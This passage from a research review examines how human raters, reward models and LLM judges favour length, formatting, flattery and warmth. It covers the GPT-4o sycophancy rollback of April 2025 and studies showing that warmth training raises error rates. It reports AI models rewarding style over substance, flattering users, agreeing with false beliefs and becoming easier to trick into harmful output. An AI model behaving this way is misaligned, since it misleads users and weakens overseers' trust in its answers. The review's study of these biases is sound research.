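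The evidence does not suggest that formatting alone distorts votes much. Soumik's two raters were nearly indifferent to it, and LMSYS found only small effects for headings, lists and bold text after accounting for length. When two answers are equally good, it does no harm for the tidier layout to decide the vote, and a ranking that ignored layout would describe users' experience less accurately.

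The defence is weaker for assertiveness and warmth, because the evidence there is about mistakes. Hosking's raters were looking for errors and missed more of them in confident prose. Yazan's participants were trying to choose the right answer, and a friendly chatbot more often led them to the wrong one. A person can value kindness for its own sake and still object when it leads them to believe something false.

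The purpose of a ranking also matters, as it did for student ratings. Someone choosing a chatbot to talk to every day might sensibly use the uncorrected votes, but someone who reads the same ranking as a list of the most capable models is likely to be misled. Marsh's advice to report separate scores applies here too, and Arena partly does this with its switches for style and factuality. But most people see only a site's default order, and a company will usually quote whichever number is highest in its press release.

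Style control cannot separate harmless preferences from harmful ones. It estimates the average effect of an extra paragraph on votes and subtracts that amount from the score of every model that writes one, whether the paragraph explains the answer, pads it or makes a false claim sound well supported.

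## Reward models and automated judges: copying or exaggerating raters' taste for style

Arena can adjust its ranking for length and formatting after people have voted. A developer who trains a chatbot on votes has a harder problem, because the reward model can learn to score an answer's form instead of its quality.

### How a reward model learns from votes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and produces a single score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to link these scores to votes, the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena also uses. Here, though, each answer has its own strength, which the network computes from the text. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

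A reward model can use anything in the text that helps to predict raters' votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A network that could detect only lists would fit those votes best by giving every list a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. Real networks detect much more, but a list is far easier to detect than a wrong date. Raters may have liked lists, or careful answers may have come as lists more often. Either could produce the same votes, so a network could learn the bonus in both cases.

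Training a chatbot on these scores can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. Raters who choose the list 65.5% of the time still choose prose about a third of the time. But the chatbot would gain 0.64 points whenever it wrote a list, so it would learn to always write one unless something else in the training prevented this. The chatbot could therefore end up with a more extreme style than the raters wanted, even if the reward model copied their preferences perfectly.

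### Changing one feature of an answer

To find out what reward models respond to, Bharadwaj and colleagues altered written answers roughly as Ware and Williams had altered lectures. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (which they call sycophancy) and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so that both versions carried the traces that rewriting leaves.

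Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data also scored the pairs, and three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) served as automated judges.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. They matched people best on lists, where the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs and chose the list about as often as people did. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

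Automated judges chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs. Two raters choosing at random would disagree on 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the presence of a feature with preferences. The average correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so on average the model tended to prefer responses with the added features, while people slightly disliked them. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, which understates the difference because the signs are opposite.

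Jargon suggests how reward models can come to exaggerate raters' taste for style. In the Skywork data, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, but people liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers. Answers with technical terms were probably often better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to reward the terms.

Part of the gap between models and people comes from how the experiment counts choices. A reward model always picks the answer with the higher score, so a small bonus for lists would make it pick the list in every pair that was otherwise equal. People with an equally slight preference for lists would sometimes pick the other answer. Taking the majority of three people narrows this difference, but if each person picked the list 65.5% of the time, the majority would pick it only about 73% of the time.

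The edits also did not isolate style perfectly. Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a longer answer adds technical vocabulary, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of stress hormones to a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise. Someone who preferred the longer version might have done so because of the extra information.

### Assertive and emotional wording

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *JudgeBiasBench*, a test that sets style against quality. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. A language model then removed a feature such as assertive wording from the better answer and added it to the worse one. In their illustration, the wrong answer becomes "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." A second model checked that the better answer was still better, and the researchers dropped pairs where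 it wasn't.

They tested 18 judges, seven of them reward models. For some of these, the table shows the share of originally correct judgments that became wrong once the worse answer had the feature.

| Judge | Longer | Formatted | Assertive | Flattering | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 18% | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 41% | 35% | 40% | 22% |
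| Prometheus 7B (trained as a judge) | 51% | 53% | 68% | 45% | 51% |
| Skywork v0.2 (reward model) | 22% | 47% | 22% | 14% | 15% |
| Skywork V2 Llama (reward model) | 16% | 20% | 6% | 14% | 5% |

Assertive wording misled the weaker judges badly and the stronger ones only occasionally. Emotional wording usually had a smaller effect. Formatting misled most of the judges, including the strongest, more than either kind of wording did.

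These percentages overstate the damage to the best judges, because they leave out judgments that went from wrong to right. Across all twelve manipulations in the test, which also included the order of the answers and cues to the writer's race or gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct judgments and gained 291, a net loss of about 2% of all its judgments. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, a net loss of about 22%.

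The test also can't show whether the automated judges copied a human weakness or had one of their own, because Zhou and colleagues did not ask people to judge the rewritten pairs. People might have changed their judgments too, since Hosking's paid raters missed more errors when the answers were assertive.

### Formatted text, and a warning about measuring it

Soumik compared five automated judges with two human raters on 30 pairs of answers, each pair giving the same content as formatted text and as plain prose. The human raters chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and the table shows how often each judge did. The last column comes from a separate test with answers padded to nearly three times their length, where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the longer answer.

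| Judge | Chose the formatted version | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −0.04 |

Four of the five models chose formatting 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. With so few human judgments, the true human rate could be as high as 70%, so the gap is convincing for the two Gemini models and Claude but not for Llama. Models that preferred formatted answers did not always prefer longer ones. Claude strongly preferred formatting but slightly preferred shorter answers.

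Some of the preference for formatting may be sensible, since headings and lists help a technical explanation more than a story. On a larger set of pairs, Claude always chose the formatted version for questions about mathematics and facts but had no preference in creative writing.

Soumik's human raters also differ from Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who liked lists about as much as the reward models did. The difference could come from the small number of raters or the kind of formatting, since turning a sentence into a numbered list is a different edit from adding headings and bold text. Whether a model exaggerates people's taste for formatting therefore depends heavily on which people and which formatting a researcher uses.

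The length of the test text also affects some judges' formatting bias. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) measured this bias by adding a bullet point to generated answers and asking judge models which version was more faithful to the source. Ballı discovered the effect of length because a bug had cut some answers to about two words. DeepSeek's model chose the bulleted version 24% of the time for the shortest English answers and 43% for the shortest Turkish ones, but 81% for Turkish answers of 16 words or more. GLM's rate fell from about 90% to 65% as answers got longer, while Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose the bulleted version at any length.

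Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, so some of these preferences may reflect the order rather than the formatting. The short and long Turkish answers also came from different models. The warning still holds, because a study using only short answers would have found that DeepSeek's model favored plain answers, and one using only long answers would have found that it favored formatted ones.

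Researchers can also test only for the biases they think of. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a large model to analyse smaller judges' mistakes and suggest new biases, such as overvaluing novelty. They then used it to change wrong answers to appeal to these biases, which raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 points on average. The search found 48 biases in a judge with 1.5 billion parameters and 19 in one from the same family with 14 billion. These counts are probably too high, since Lai and colleagues accepted any bias that raised the error rate at all, and some would do so by chance.

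These experiments suggest that some style bias comes from raters and some from the models. The reward models seem to have learned their preference for lists from the raters' own taste, as expressed in their votes. But people who saw jargon and vagueness in isolation mostly didn't prefer them, so training must have added that preference. The automated judges also favor flattery much more than people do. Collecting more careful votes would help with bias that comes from raters, but bias added by the model could remain even if every rater were careful.

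### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

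A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is like a student rating with only two possible scores. Users press the button just after reading the answer, usually before finding out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The checks before release failed for a similar reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The new model did well, as one would expect, since it was trained on the same signal. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several worried about its tone, but OpenAI trusted the users' positive reactions and released it.

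OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Its account is candid, but it is the company's own early assessment and has no figures for how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The other changes, including new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, may have mattered as much.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

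The GPT-4o case began with a signal of approval. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute instead tested whether training a model only to sound warmer could also change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

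Warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, apart from one small model, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

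In the lecture experiments, researchers could change an actor's delivery without changing the script. Here, the training examples kept their original content, but the models trained on them gave different answers. As one explanation, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human writing, since people soften hard truths to be kind.

Any further training can damage a model, so they also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates stayed close to the original models' or fell by up to 13 points. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), ran this check on only two models.

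The cold rewrites are a good but imperfect control, because a direct style might itself improve accuracy and so hide damage from the training. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) also trained on the original replies, with no change of tone, using 15,870 conversations from the same public source. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training on each kind of reply.

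| Model and test | Before | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B, common misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1, common misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Most of the damage occurred without added warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the long, chatty training conversations and the short factual test questions.

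This objection is serious, but it doesn't fully rule out warmth as a cause of the lost accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations as the Oxford team, which gives a model more chance to drift whatever the tone. The objection also doesn't explain why the Oxford team's cold versions kept their accuracy when trained on the same conversations as the warm ones.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is less favourable to warmth than their title suggests. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and gave every reply a warm tone. Accuracy on factual questions held up much better, but all three models scored lower on a test of whether they stay honest under pressure, falling from 50 to 27, from 31 to 22 and from 68 to 55. This set had no version with an unchanged tone, so the cause of the fall is uncertain.

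The evidence on safety is also mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to trick into producing harmful material. They reduced the problem by rewriting the users' messages in the training conversations to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies, so that the models saw examples of being kind without giving in.

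### How much the remedies help

The most direct way to correct a reward model's bias toward a feature is to train it on pairs in which the losing answer has that feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by adding a feature to answers raters had rejected and training the reward models further on the new pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had chosen lists and flattery no more often than people did, so the extra training made them choose both too rarely.

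The same risk affects a more impressive result from Zhou and colleagues. They trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer contained a subtle error and strongly displayed some misleading feature. After training, such features overturned 12.2% of one reward model's correct judgments, down from 33.3%, and 9.3% of another's, down from 31.2%. Accuracy on the original pairs fell only slightly, from 77.0% to 75.5% in the first model and from 79.8% to 77.2% in the second.

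However, the first model was now right about 80.5% of the pairs with misleading features, compared with 75.5% of the originals. The second shows the same pattern. A judge that ignored style should do about equally well on both sets. The judges probably learned to count the features against an answer, because in training the features always appeared in the worse one. The test also puts the style features in the worse answer, so it rewards this reversed bias on most pairs, though it adds the race and gender cues to the better answer. A fairer test would also include pairs in which the better answer is the confident or well-formatted one.

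Better preference data may be a safer remedy. In the table above, assertive wording changed 6% of the newer Skywork reward model's judgments, compared with 22% of the older one's. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to larger and more carefully filtered training data.

People who use a chatbot as a judge can't usually retrain it, but they can change its instructions. In Soumik's tests, asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the preference for formatting from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, on the same scale as padding. Claude's agreement with people's votes on a separate set of 400 comparisons rose from 58% to 65%. But the same instruction made GPT-4o, which had been neutral about padding, prefer the padded answer (+0.26), and removed Claude's slight preference for brevity. Soumik found no method that reduced the preference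 for length in every judge and recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them.

Shi and colleagues trained the chatbots themselves on examples whose tone matched the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when the user was wrong and warm only for emotional support. On the test of honesty under pressure, all three models did better with this mixture than with warmth throughout, scoring 42 instead of 27, 51 instead of 22 and 62 instead of 55. Two of the three still scored lower than before any training, and the Llama model got worse at writing code. The mixture also raised the share of questions on which the Llama model resisted agreeing with the user from 3.7% to 9.6%, so it still gave in more than 90% of the time.
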